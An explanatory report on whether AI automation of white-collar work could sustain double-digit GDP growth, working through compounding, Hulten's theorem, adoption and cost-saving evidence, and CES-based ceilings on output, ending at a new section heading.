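# Could automating white-collar work produce persistent double-digit economic growth?

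## What persistent double-digit growth would mean

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services that an economy produces. In the United States and other rich countries, it has been a few percent a year for generations. AI systems now do part of the work of programmers, lawyers, analysts and clerks. More than half of American workers do office and professional work of this kind, and some leaders of AI companies expect automating it to push growth in rich countries to 10 percent a year or higher.

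### Real GDP and compounding

In this report, double-digit growth means that the real gross domestic product (GDP) of a whole economy grows by at least 10 percent a year. This growth counts as persistent if it lasts at least a decade, and 20 years is a stricter test. GDP is the market value of the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year, and real GDP adjusts it for inflation. If spending on output rises by 10 percent while prices rise by 8 percent, real GDP grows by slightly less than 2 percent.

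Growth compounds because each year's increase applies to a total that includes earlier increases. At a constant annual growth rate *g*, written as a decimal, output after *T* years is today's output multiplied by (1 + *g*)^*T*. Over many years, small differences in the rate therefore produce very large differences in output.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 10 years | Size after 20 years |
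|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 7% | 10 | 2.0 times | 3.9 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 times | 6.7 times |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 times | 38 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 14 times | 190 times |

*Own calculation from the formula above.*

Growth of 7 percent a year has precedents. China, Japan and South Korea kept up roughly that pace for long stretches while they were catching up with richer countries (Harford 2025, *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow*). No economy already at the frontier has done so. Most of the literature uses the term "explosive growth" for rates starting at 30 percent, though some authors reserve it for a growth rate that itself keeps rising. Rounding can cause large errors at these rates. Harford treats 20 percent growth as three doublings a decade, which makes children about 500 times richer than their parents after 30 years; exact compounding gives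 about 240 times.

AI's effect on growth should be measured against the path GDP would have followed without it. For the United States, a common assumption is growth of 2 percent a year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from a research institute at the AI company Anthropic, builds that figure from 1.67 percent growth in output per worker and 0.33 percent growth in the labor force. Compared with this path, an economy growing at 10 percent a year is 2.1 times as large after ten years and 4.5 times as large after twenty (own calculation). Predicting that AI will bring two decades of 10 percent growth therefore means predicting that it will make the economy 4.5 times as large as it would otherwise have been, which is often easier to judge. Nearly all of the increase would have to come from output per worker, because labor force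 growth of 0.33 percent contributes almost nothing to a 10 percent rate.

### Level effects and growth effects

A burst of fast growth can have two different causes. In *On the mechanics of economic development* (1988), the economist Robert Lucas distinguished "growth effects", which change the slope of an economy's long-run path, from "level effects", which shift the path up or down without changing its slope. His example of a level effect was removing trade barriers. Production becomes more efficient and output rises to a higher path, then growth returns to its old rate. By the same reasoning, Lucas wrote, it is no paradox if centrally planned economies grow about as fast as market economies despite their waste, because waste lowers the level of output but need not lower its growth rate.

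Suppose AI makes the economy 30 percent more productive over the three years firms take to adopt it, then brings no further gains. If the underlying trend is 2 percent, growth is 11.3 percent a year for those three years and returns to 2 percent in the fourth.

| Year | No-AI path | 30% gain over three years | Persistent 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 102 | 111 | 110 |
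| 2 | 104 | 124 | 121 |
| 3 | 106 | 138 | 133 |
| 4 | 108 | 141 | 146 |
| 10 | 122 | 158 | 259 |
| 20 | 149 | 193 | 673 |

*Own calculation. Output in year 0 = 100.*

For three years, the economy with the one-time gain is ahead of the one that has moved to 10 percent growth. A statistician could not tell from those three years of GDP which of the two had occurred. After ten years, the economy growing at 10 percent is far ahead. The one-time gain in the third column leaves people permanently 30 percent better off than they would have been, but it produces a three-year boom rather than persistent double-digit growth.

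The claim still fails if firms adopt more slowly. If they spread the same 30 percent gain over ten years, growth averages 4.7 percent (own calculation) and no year reaches double digits. Lucas made the same point with a 5 percent gain, which he called enormous for the removal of an inefficiency. Spread over ten years, it adds half a percentage point a year to growth. He argued that stretching out a level effect cannot make the rise in growth "both large and sustained". The exception is a very large level effect. A one-time gain that multiplied output by 2.1 over ten years would look like persistent double-digit growth, but only for that decade, which is one reason to test 20 years as well.

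*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses three examples to distinguish how inventions affect growth. The light bulb raised productivity by improving visibility and reducing accidents, but once every workplace had bulbs, it stopped adding to growth. The electric dynamo first replaced the belts that carried power from a steam engine to the machines, then let firms rearrange their factories. Each change brought a one-time gain like the light bulb's, but the gains overlapped and the dynamo itself kept improving. The compound microscope represents inventions that make further invention easier. The paper finds that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, has characteristics of both the dynamo and the microscope.

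That is a reason to expect a longer boost than the light bulb gave. But the finding is qualitative, so it does not show whether the boost would add half a percentage point to annual growth or eight. The same authors also stress that economies have historically taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies.

### Tasks, income shares and productivity

To estimate how AI that can do office work would change GDP, economists usually describe production as a collection of tasks. A task is a kind of work that either a person or a machine can perform, such as reviewing a contract or asking a patient about past illnesses. Korinek and colleagues also distinguish a task from its individual instances, because at any time AI will handle some contract reviews and people will do the rest. A task is automated when a machine does it outright, and augmented when a worker still does it but works faster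 with AI.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) defines automation as the switch of a task from labor to capital, the economist's term for machines, buildings, software and other equipment. A firm makes the switch when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker for that task, given the wage and the cost of capital. By this definition automation is centuries old. Combine harvesters took over threshing, and software and simple machines took over most of what elevator operators, typists and travel agents used to do.

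The income from production goes partly to workers and partly to the owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues put the labor share at 60 percent of US income before AI, which leaves a capital share of 40 percent. These shares serve as weights. They indicate how much a 1 percent change in labor or in capital matters for total output, and they enter the definition of total factor productivity (TFP), output per combined unit of labor and capital:

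TFP growth = GDP growth − (labor share × growth of labor) − (capital share × growth of capital)

In Korinek and colleagues' no-AI path, GDP and capital both grow at 2 percent a year and labor grows at 0.33 percent. Output per worker therefore grows at 1.67 percent a year, and TFP grows at 2.0 − 0.6 × 0.33 − 0.4 × 2.0, or 1 percent. Some forecasts of AI's effect are for GDP, others for output per worker or TFP, and comparing one author's TFP forecast with another's GDP forecast is one of the most common mistakes in the debate.

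### Who does white-collar work

White-collar work, which economists also call cognitive work, covers management, professional, sales and office occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 163.5 million employed people in the United States in 2025. Management, business and financial jobs made up 19.0 percent of them, professional jobs 24.6 percent, sales 8.7 percent, and office and administrative support 10.1 percent. Together that is about 62 percent, or 102 million people. (The 2025 figures average eleven months, because a government shutdown prevented the October survey.)

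The category includes accountants and programmers, but also nurses, schoolteachers and shop assistants, whose work includes a good deal that software can't do from a data center. It excludes cooks, care aides, police officers, builders, mechanics, factory workers and drivers, though some of them spend part of the day on paperwork. Korinek and colleagues divide jobs the same way and arrive at 62.4 percent, but acknowledge that any two-way split simplifies. The figure is best read as a generous upper limit on the share of work that AI could do without robots.

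White-collar workers hold 62 percent of jobs, but their pay makes up a smaller share of GDP. Workers receive about 60 percent of national income, so if white-collar workers earned the average wage, their pay would be about 37 percent of GDP (own calculation, 0.62 × 0.60). Their actual share is higher to the extent that they earn more than other workers.

### The American record since 1870

Skeptics of an AI boom usually begin with a chart of average income per person in the United States since about 1870. On a scale where steady growth appears as a straight line, the chart shows a nearly straight line rising 2 percent a year. The Stanford growth economist Charles Jones (2025) said in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, that the chart was already in his doctoral dissertation. The Great Depression appears as a drop and the Second World War as a rebound,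 but neither moved the trend for long.

Growth per person stayed at about 2 percent a year even as major new technologies arrived. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the economist Timothy Taylor, quotes Jones's list of them, which starts with experimental electric lighting in the 1870s and continues with the electrified factory, the internal combustion engine, airplanes, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet. Several of these automated parts of research as well as parts of production, as optimists expect AI to do. Computing is the sharpest case. A desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, and anyone told of this in advance might well have predicted an economic take-off.

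Jones's explanation is that new ideas get harder to find. Growth would have petered out if invention had stopped at the steam engine, so each major technology since may have been needed just to keep the economy on its trend line. In this view, which Jones calls the "business as usual" scenario in slides from February 2026, AI is the next such technology. There is some sign that the economy needs a boost. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, reports that US output per hour grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and by only 1.6 percent a year since.

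If growth without AI were going to fall to 1 percent a year, AI could add a full percentage point and measured growth would still be the usual 2 percent. Such a slowdown could not mask double-digit growth. Income per person multiplies about twentyfold in 150 years at 2 percent annual growth, but would do so in 31 years at 10 percent (own calculation).

The straight line is limited evidence because it covers one country over one period, and growth rates have changed before. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* cites Tom Davidson, who wrote a 2021 report on explosive growth for the funder Open Philanthropy. He points out that typical growth rose from about 0.3 to 3 percent with the Industrial Revolution, and argues that a second tenfold rise is possible. Someone in 1700 who extrapolated from past growth would have missed the first. Harford warns of the opposite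 mistake. In the late 1960s, education was expanding, world population growth was near its peak and engineers were using computers to design better computers, so a forecast that growth in the leading economies would double might have seemed reasonable, but American growth slumped after 1970.

Jones himself does not treat the record as decisive. In the San Francisco talk, he called continued 2 percent growth the worst case and said he expected AI to change things profoundly over 25 years, though perhaps not over five. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers an acceleration "distinctly possible" but expects weak links to slow it. A weak link is an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output, however fast other tasks improve. The record seems most useful as a starting point for forecasts. Someone who predicts 10 percent growth should be able to explain what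 AI will do that electricity and computers did not.

### The dispute, and how to test it

Some leaders of AI companies expect the automation of cognitive work to lift growth in rich countries to 10 percent a year or more. Many academic economists expect AI to add a fraction of a percentage point to trend growth of about 2 percent a year.

Even the units of the two sides can mislead. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts an estimate of 0.71 percent with scenarios that reach 18 percent, but the first number is a productivity gain over ten whole years and the second is GDP growth in a single year. Most of the remaining distance comes from different answers to a handful of questions, and each answer feeds into the next:

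1. If AI takes over a given share of tasks, at a given saving on each, by how much does total output rise?
2. How far does the work that people still do hold that gain back?
3. What do the first two answers give in a concrete case, with AI doing half of white-collar work in 2030?
4. Once AI has taken over those tasks, does growth stay high or return to its earlier rate?
5. How much would the economy have to invest, year after year, to keep growing at 10 percent?
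6. Could AI that does research supply new ideas fast enough to keep growth going?
7. Which limits outside the office, in energy, materials and physical work, would bind first?
8. Who buys the extra output if wages fall, and how much of what AI produces does GDP count at all?
9. How do the published forecasts look beside what economies have actually done?

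## Turning a share of automated tasks into a gain in output

Most forecasters estimate this gain with a rule that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When one part of production gets cheaper, TFP rises by roughly the percentage fall in its cost multiplied by its share of GDP. Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 2 percent of GDP and new software cuts its cost by a quarter. The economy can then produce the same output with 0.5 percent fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.5 percent. A forecaster doesn't need to know how bookkeeping interacts with other work, because in a competitive economy the amount firms spend on a task already reflects what the task contributes.

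In a column for Project Syndicate, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu reduced Hulten's theorem to a single product, the share of tasks automated times the average cost saving. Augmented tasks count in the same way as automated ones because, as Korinek and colleagues show, only the fall in cost matters for TFP. For AI, the product has four terms:

TFP gain ≈ labor share × share of tasks AI can affect × share of those actually done with AI × cost saving on each

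The labor share comes first because the next term is a share of the work people do, not of GDP. With the values that Korinek and colleagues assign to mid-2026, the gain so far is:

0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.35 ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 percent (own calculation)

On these figures, AI does 1.4 percent of the work that people did in 2024, the last year before the use of language models spread. The 0.3 percent gain is the total since then, or less than 0.2 percentage points a year. The last term is a logarithm, so a value of 0.35 means that a worker gets about 42 percent more done in an hour, or does the same work in about 30 percent less time.

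### Which tasks AI can affect

Some measures of exposure are based on what AI could do, and the choice of definition alone can triple the resulting forecast. Aghion and Bunel (2024) collected several of these measures in *AI and Growth*. Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model could significantly reduce the time it takes, which gave 19.9 percent of GDP. Gmyrek and colleagues used a similar method and found that 18.5 percent of tasks in advanced countries were exposed. Pizzinelli and colleagues looked instead at the abilities that jobs require, and found 60 percent for the United States and 68 percent for the United Kingdom.

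Korinek and colleagues score each occupation by the share of its working time spent on tasks for which people already make significant work-related use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Use that only assists a worker counts half. The score averages 22 percent in white-collar occupations and 1 percent in all others, or 14 percent overall. They call this conservative because tasks with little Claude use count as zero and the data date from late 2025. The estimate also relies on data from one company's product. Their upper limit for the overall score is 62.4 percent, which counts all white-collar work.

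Ratings of what AI could do, known as exposure measures, are a weak guide to who uses it. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, linked a national survey to detailed job tasks and found that these measures explain only about half of the variation in use across workers. Some people use AI for many tasks while others in similar jobs do not, so a forecaster needs separate evidence on use.

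### How much of that work people do with AI

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares surveys of AI use in the United States. Their estimates for the same two months range from 12 to 78 percent.

| What the survey counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job daily | 12% | November 2025 |
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% | December 2025 |
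| Workers who use generative AI for their job at all | 41% | November 2025 |
| Workers whose firm uses language models | 54% | November 2025 |
| Workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% | November 2025 |

Much of the spread comes from what each survey counts. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9 percent of US firms but employ 56 percent of workers, and they adopt AI more than small firms do. The share of firms that use AI is therefore much lower than the share of workers employed at firms that use it.

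The share of firms using AI has since grown, from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Census Bureau figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026). Comparisons over longer periods are risky because the Bureau has changed its question twice. According to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the Bureau used to ask only about AI in producing goods or services, and in November 2025 it broadened the question to any business function. In October 2026, following an executive order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

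The formula needs the share of individual contract reviews, reports or customer calls that people handle with AI. None of these surveys measures that share, but it must be well below the share of firms or workers who use AI at all. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports from a Census supplement that 57 percent of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but executives' use averaged only 1.5 hours a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week.

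Korinek and colleagues chose 10 percent because they think adopters use AI for few tasks and for only some instances of each. This is a judgment, and the true figure could easily be half or double that. Bick and colleagues' survey gives some reason to go higher, since at least one in five workers use AI on 40 percent of job tasks. But the survey counts workers as users even if they use AI for a task only now and then, and Equitable Growth's summary describes adoption as widespread but shallow.

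### How much AI saves on each task

Evidence on savings comes mostly from trials in which some workers get an AI tool and others don't. Aghion and Bunel summarize three. In a customer service firm, workers with an AI assistant became 14 percent more productive in the first month and about 25 percent more productive after three. In the other two studies, the gain was 40 percent for professional writing and 56 percent for programming. Field experiments with a coding assistant at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer found a smaller effect, about 26 percent more code submissions a week, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*.

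Korinek and colleagues use values from 0.30 to 0.45 for mid-2026. Researchers at Anthropic arrived at 1.6 from conversations with Claude, which would mean that people work five times as fast. Conversation logs probably overstate the savings, since they leave out most of the time people later spend checking and correcting the result. Trials may also overstate them, because researchers tend to choose tasks with a clear measure of success. Acemoglu expects smaller savings on work where the right decision depends on context and nobody can easily tell who did well. However, the three trials that Aghion and Bunel cite may understate current savings, because they date from 2023, when the tools were much weaker.

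SmartBrief describes the writing experiment as cutting completion time by roughly 40 percent, while Aghion and Bunel treat it as a 40 percent gain in productivity. These differ because a worker who needs 40 percent less time produces 67 percent more per hour. The log saving is 0.51 under the first reading and 0.34 under the second (own calculation).

Workers' own reports of time saved offer a check on the whole product. Without the labor share, the mid-2026 formula implies that AI saves about 0.5 percent of labor costs. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), workers who used AI in November 2024 reported saving 5.4 percent of their hours, or 1.4 percent of the hours of all workers, including nonusers. SmartBrief reports that the overall figure was 1.6 percent by early 2025, and it has probably risen since. In business and financial occupations,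 the saving rose from 1.5 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 3.2 percent a year later, according to the same researchers' *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026).

If workers had put all the time they saved in early 2025 into extra output, TFP would have risen by about 1 percent, three times what the formula gives for mid-2026 (own calculation). But nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. The time savings and the executives' reports could both be accurate if workers spend the saved time on breaks, or on polishing work that was already good enough. A gain between zero and 1 percent seems to fit the evidence, and 0.3 percent is a reasonable central figure.

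### Two estimates from 2024

Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast in an April 2024 working paper, later published as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). Aghion and Bunel responded in June 2024, using the same formula with larger inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek and colleagues, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Share of those done with AI | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
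| Cost saving on each | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Labor share | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| TFP gain | 0.7% over ten years | 6.8% over ten years | 0.3% so far |

*Korinek and colleagues' TFP gain is an own calculation from their inputs.*

Acemoglu thought even 0.7 percent might be too high, and lowered it to less than 0.55 percent to allow for tasks that are harder for AI to learn. Aghion and Bunel's figure is almost ten times the original 0.7 percent because they assume exposure 3.0 times as high, use 2.2 times as wide and savings 1.5 times as large (own calculation). They got a gain of 0.07 percentage points a year when they combined the lowest values they considered plausible, and 1.24 when they combined the highest.

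Aghion and Bunel have a good argument that the share of tasks for which firms find AI worth using will rise above Acemoglu's 23 percent. That figure comes from a study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, software that interprets images. It is the share of vision tasks for which firms would have found AI worth the money at the time. Aghion and Bunel point out that computing costs have been falling by about 22 percent a year, which would raise the share to around 50 percent within ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80 percent.

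Their exposure figure is harder to defend. A definition broad enough to cover 60 percent of work must include many tasks where AI helps only modestly. Yet they apply a 40 percent saving, taken from trials of tasks that suited AI well, to the half of this work that they expect firms to do with AI. A higher estimate of exposure should usually be paired with a lower estimate of the average saving.

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) lists the assumptions behind more than a dozen forecasts. Several made after Acemoglu's, including work from the International Monetary Fund and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, reuse the 23 percent figure he used. When these forecasts agree that the gain will be small, it is partly because they share this one number from a study of image recognition.

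Acemoglu's estimate now looks too low. If Korinek and colleagues' inputs are about right, by mid-2026 the economy had already made two fifths of the gain he expected over ten years. Aghion and Bunel's estimate still requires AI to spread from 1.4 percent of work to 30 percent. Even if it does, annual TFP growth would rise by 0.68 percentage points, and they expect that boost to end once the whole economy has adopted AI.

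### Why GDP rises more than TFP

A rise in TFP makes new equipment more profitable, so firms invest until capital has caught up with the higher level of output. This adds to GDP but not to TFP. If labor stays the same and capital eventually grows in proportion to GDP, the definition of TFP gives:

GDP gain = TFP gain + 0.4 × GDP gain

and therefore:

GDP gain = TFP gain ÷ 0.6

The 0.3 percent rise in TFP becomes a 0.5 percent rise in GDP. Forecasters at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, made a similar conversion. Cunningham reports that they expect AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 points to labor productivity growth.

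GDP rises more when AI automates tasks than when it assists workers. A lawyer who drafts faster with AI needs little new equipment. If software drafts the contract alone, the economy needs more computers, and the lawyer moves on to other work. Output then grows both because drafting is cheaper and because there is more capital. Suppose three quarters of AI use automates tasks, and one new task for people appears for every four that AI takes over. With the mid-2026 inputs, Korinek and colleagues' equations then give a GDP gain of about 0.9 percent, three times the TFP gain (own calculation). In one of their scenarios for 2030, TFP is 3.1 percent higher and GDP 8.3 percent higher than without AI.

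The additional GDP requires data centers, which take time to build and which someone has to finance. The owners of that capital collect the return.

Mixing up the two measures can make a sound calculation look wrong. Cunningham quotes a 2023 essay by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek in which AI makes white-collar workers 30 percent more productive. They multiply this by 60 percent, the white-collar share of the total wage bill, and get an 18 percent rise in productivity and output. This is too large for a TFP gain because it leaves out the labor share, which would reduce it to 11 percent. But once capital has adjusted, an 11 percent gain in TFP raises GDP by 18 percent (own calculation).

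### Common errors

Exposure figures measure how much work AI could affect, but readers often take them for forecasts of use. The Penn Wharton Budget Model estimates that generative AI could substantially affect 40 percent of US GDP, but that firms will probably apply it to about 10 percent. It forecasts a total gain in output of 1.5 percent by 2035. In the mid-2026 calculation, omitting the adjustment for actual use would raise the estimated gain from 0.3 percent to almost 3 percent.

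Acemoglu's 0.71 percent is a ten-year total, so reading it as an annual rate also produces a tenfold error. The economist Tyler Cowen warned readers of the blog Marginal Revolution (2024) against this misreading, though he thought 0.71 percentage points a year would have been plausible.

Other forecasts assume that AI stays at its present ability. They let its use spread for ten years but take the saving on each task from a completed trial. Jones and Tonetti show that this matters because a firm that switches as soon as a machine becomes as cheap as a worker saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, as the machine improves in ways the worker would not have. The LessWrong essay *contra acemoglu on ai* makes a related criticism of Acemoglu, who sets aside improvements in tasks that machines already perform. The history of computing suggests that these improvements can be large.

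The size of the saving limits the total gain. If people did all white-collar work with AI at today's saving of 0.35, the formula would give a TFP gain of 0.6 × 0.624 × 1 × 0.35, or about 13 percent (own calculation). Even after capital adjusts, this is far too small to double GDP relative to the no-AI path, as ten years of double-digit growth would require. For white-collar automation to produce such growth, AI would have to become much better at each task or raise output in some way that this formula leaves out.

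Hulten's theorem, however, is exact only for small changes, because it holds each task's share of spending fixed, so it becomes unreliable when savings are large. Korinek and colleagues test it on a case in which AI does 12 percent of all work with a saving of 0.45. The formula gives a TFP gain of 3.2 percent, close to the exact solution of 2.9 percent. The error can be much larger if a task that accounts for 10 percent of costs becomes 99 percent cheaper. The saving is then 4.6 in logarithms, and the formula gives a gain of 46 percent. But if the economy needs a fixed amount of that task for each unit of output, making it nearly free releases only the tenth of resources that went into it, and output rises by about 11 percent (own calculation). The true gain depends on how well more of the cheap task can make up for less of everything else.

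## Allowing for the work that is not automated

Economists measure how well one task can make up for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If legal research becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to court appearances, law firms will use σ percent more research relative to appearances. When σ is below 1, their relative use of research grows by less than its relative price falls, so research takes a smaller share of their spending. When σ is above 1, it takes a larger share.

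### Why unlimited output of some tasks leaves the total finite

Most of the literature combines tasks with a single equation, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = (Σ αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Yᵢ is the output of task *i*, αᵢ is its weight, and Y is total output. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. At σ = 0.5 it equals −1, so each task adds αᵢ/Yᵢ to the sum, and total output is 1 divided by the sum. As one task's output grows, its term shrinks, so the sum falls and total output rises. But that term can't fall below zero, and the other tasks' terms remain in the sum.

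Suppose an economy has two tasks of equal weight, designing buildings and constructing them. The table shows total output, which starts at 1, as design output grows and construction output stays the same.

| Output of design | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.34 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1.35 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
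| Unlimited | 1.35 | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

*Own calculation from the CES equation.*

At σ = 0.5, even an unlimited supply of designs only doubles total output, because construction then limits it. In Jones's example, a computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

When design doubles, as in the first row of the table, the four values of σ give fairly similar results. The results diverge only when the change is very large, which matters for the evidence below.

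### The formula for unlimited automation

Jones and Tonetti use the CES equation to work out what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some group of tasks. In a competitive economy, a group's share of total spending equals its share of the sum in the equation. If that share is *s*, infinite productivity makes the group's term vanish and leaves 1 − *s* of the sum. Raising this to the power σ/(σ−1), to get from the sum back to output, gives:

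new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

For small shares, the gain is roughly *s* × σ/(1−σ), or about *s* when σ = 0.5. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so at σ = 0.5, infinite productivity in all the tasks that software now performs would raise GDP by about 2 percent. At σ = 0.3, the gain would be 0.9 percent (own calculation).

Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to cognitive work. They assume that labor receives two thirds of GDP and that half of that pays for cognitive tasks, so *s* is one third. At σ = 0.3 they report an output gain of 18 percent, though the formula gives 19 percent when *s* is exactly one third. The gain is 50 percent at σ = 0.5, and output more than triples at σ = 0.75.

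The 18 percent gain from free cognitive labor seems very small, partly because Jones and Tonetti hold the output of all other tasks fixed. In their derivation, the accountants and programmers whose work has become free do nothing else, and nobody builds more machines. Their formula therefore gives no gain when σ is zero. In the last example of the previous section, σ was also zero, but output rose by 11 percent, entirely because the freed resources moved to other work.

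### The ceiling for all white-collar work

How high could GDP go if AI did all white-collar work at no cost? With a labor share of 0.6 and white-collar work at 62.4 percent of labor tasks, the work that becomes free is worth 0.374 of GDP. Of the tasks that people used to do, 1 − 0.624, or 0.376, remain. (It is a coincidence that these two numbers are so close.)

If displaced workers stay idle and the capital stock follows its no-AI path, Jones and Tonetti's formula applies directly. GDP then rises to 1.2 times its no-AI level at σ = 0.3, and to 1.6 times at σ = 0.5.

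If all the displaced workers instead move to the remaining occupations, each remaining labor task gets 1/0.376, or 2.7 times, as much labor. In the CES sum, the tasks that machines did before AI keep their weight of 0.4. The remaining labor tasks have a weight of 0.6 × 0.376, which is multiplied by (1/0.376)^((σ−1)/σ) because their output has grown. The result simplifies to:

GDP relative to the no-AI path = [0.4 + 0.6 × 0.376^(1/σ)]^(−σ/(1−σ))

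This gives 1.4 times the no-AI level at σ = 0.3 and 2.1 times at σ = 0.5.

By then the economy has far more builders, cooks and care workers, but no more buildings, kitchens or vehicles for them to use. Capital is scarce, and it earns 3.4 times its normal return at σ = 0.3 or 4.3 times at σ = 0.5. Such returns would lead firms to invest until the return was back to normal. In this model, that happens once capital has grown by the same factor as GDP. If *G* is that factor, the 0.4 in the sum becomes 0.4 × G^((σ−1)/σ), and solving for *G* gives:

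G = 0.376^(−1/(1−σ))

GDP is now 4 times its no-AI level at σ = 0.3 and 7 times at σ = 0.5. The closed-form solution in Korinek and colleagues gives the same formula if AI does every white-collar task at no cost and the return on capital stays at its normal level.

A ceiling of this kind limits how many years double-digit growth can last, because the output of an economy growing at 10 percent a year rises by about 7.8 percent a year relative to the no-AI path.

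| What adjusts | Ceiling, σ = 0.3 | Ceiling, σ = 0.5 | Years of 10% growth, σ = 0.3 | Years of 10% growth, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 3 | 6 |
| Workers move | 1.4 times | 2.1 times | 5 | 10 |
| Workers move and capital grows | 4 times | 7 times | 19 | 26 |

*Own calculation. Ceilings are multiples of GDP on the no-AI path.*

Investment makes a larger difference than the choice of σ. Unlimited free office work could sustain 10 percent growth for at most a decade without investment, but for about two decades if the capital stock also grows to four or seven times its no-AI level. Both durations are upper limits, since AI will not do all white-collar work at no cost, and the gain ends once automation is complete.

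Neither adjustment is automatic. In normal times, according to Korinek and colleagues, only about one in seven unemployed Americans who find a job moves between the white-collar group and all other occupations. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, finds that AI tends to affect occupations that require similar skills, so the jobs a displaced worker could most easily move to are often ones that AI is also changing. In Fan's model, this leads to large differences in wages but limited movement of workers. For some years, the economy could be closer to the first row of the table than to the second.

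Capital might also not adjust fully. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock rises by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its return. If that held for a change this large, the ceilings with mobile workers would be 3.7 and 5.7 times the no-AI level, instead of 4 and 7 (own calculation).

The ceiling also depends on how much work is left for people. If white-collar workers made up 70 percent of labor weighted by pay, instead of 62.4 percent, the ceilings with full adjustment would be 5.6 and 11 times. In a 2025 article for the research group Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett used a language model to classify tasks and found that people could do about 34 percent of them remotely. If AI took over only those tasks, the ceilings would fall to 1.8 and 2.3 times (own calculations). Because white-collar work includes nursing and schoolteaching, the share that AI could do without robots may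 well be closer to Barnett's figure.

### Evidence on σ

Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 mainly from studies of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which they argue must be higher than σ. When wages rise, firms can buy more of the tasks that machines already do, and they can also hand further tasks to machines. σ measures only the first response, while the capital–labor elasticity includes both, so estimates of it set an upper bound on σ. The studies they cite include a review by Gechert and colleagues, with a mean estimate of 0.3, and studies by Oberfield and Raval (0.5 to 0.7) and Young (0.4 to 0.5).

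If that argument is right, 0.3 is not a particularly pessimistic choice. All of these studies would be consistent with a lower value, though most would also be consistent with a higher one.

Their other evidence is the share of income that goes to the owners of computers. In the US private business sector, this share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computers are used much more widely. This is what we would expect if σ is below 1, because the price of computing has fallen faster than its use has grown. The data cover information-processing equipment, so the decline might partly reflect a shift of spending toward software. But if σ had been well above 1, the enormous fall in price should have made the share much larger.

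Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5, which goes back to Humlum's estimate of substitution across three broad groups of occupations. They acknowledge that other estimates are above 1, including some for occupations by Burstein, Morales and Vogel. Estimates for trade between industries tend to be much lower. *Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites Atalay's finding of values close to zero for the inputs US industries buy from one another. It also cites a model by Baqaee and Farhi with an elasticity of 0.9 among consumer goods, but only 0.001 among the inputs firms buy from each other.

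These numbers measure different kinds of substitution. A household can eat out less and travel more, but a carmaker can't make up for missing brakes with extra seats. A single σ for the whole economy has to average over both kinds.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) finds that firms are replacing workers with AI at a cost saving of 20 to 25 times. In these cases a machine replaces a person within a task, and Jones and Tonetti already treat the two as perfect substitutes there, as long as the machine can do the task at all. The finding does not settle whether more output from automated tasks can replace work that is not automated. A company could replace its entire translation department with software and still be unable to use more translation in place of warehouse work.

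### What changes as σ approaches 1

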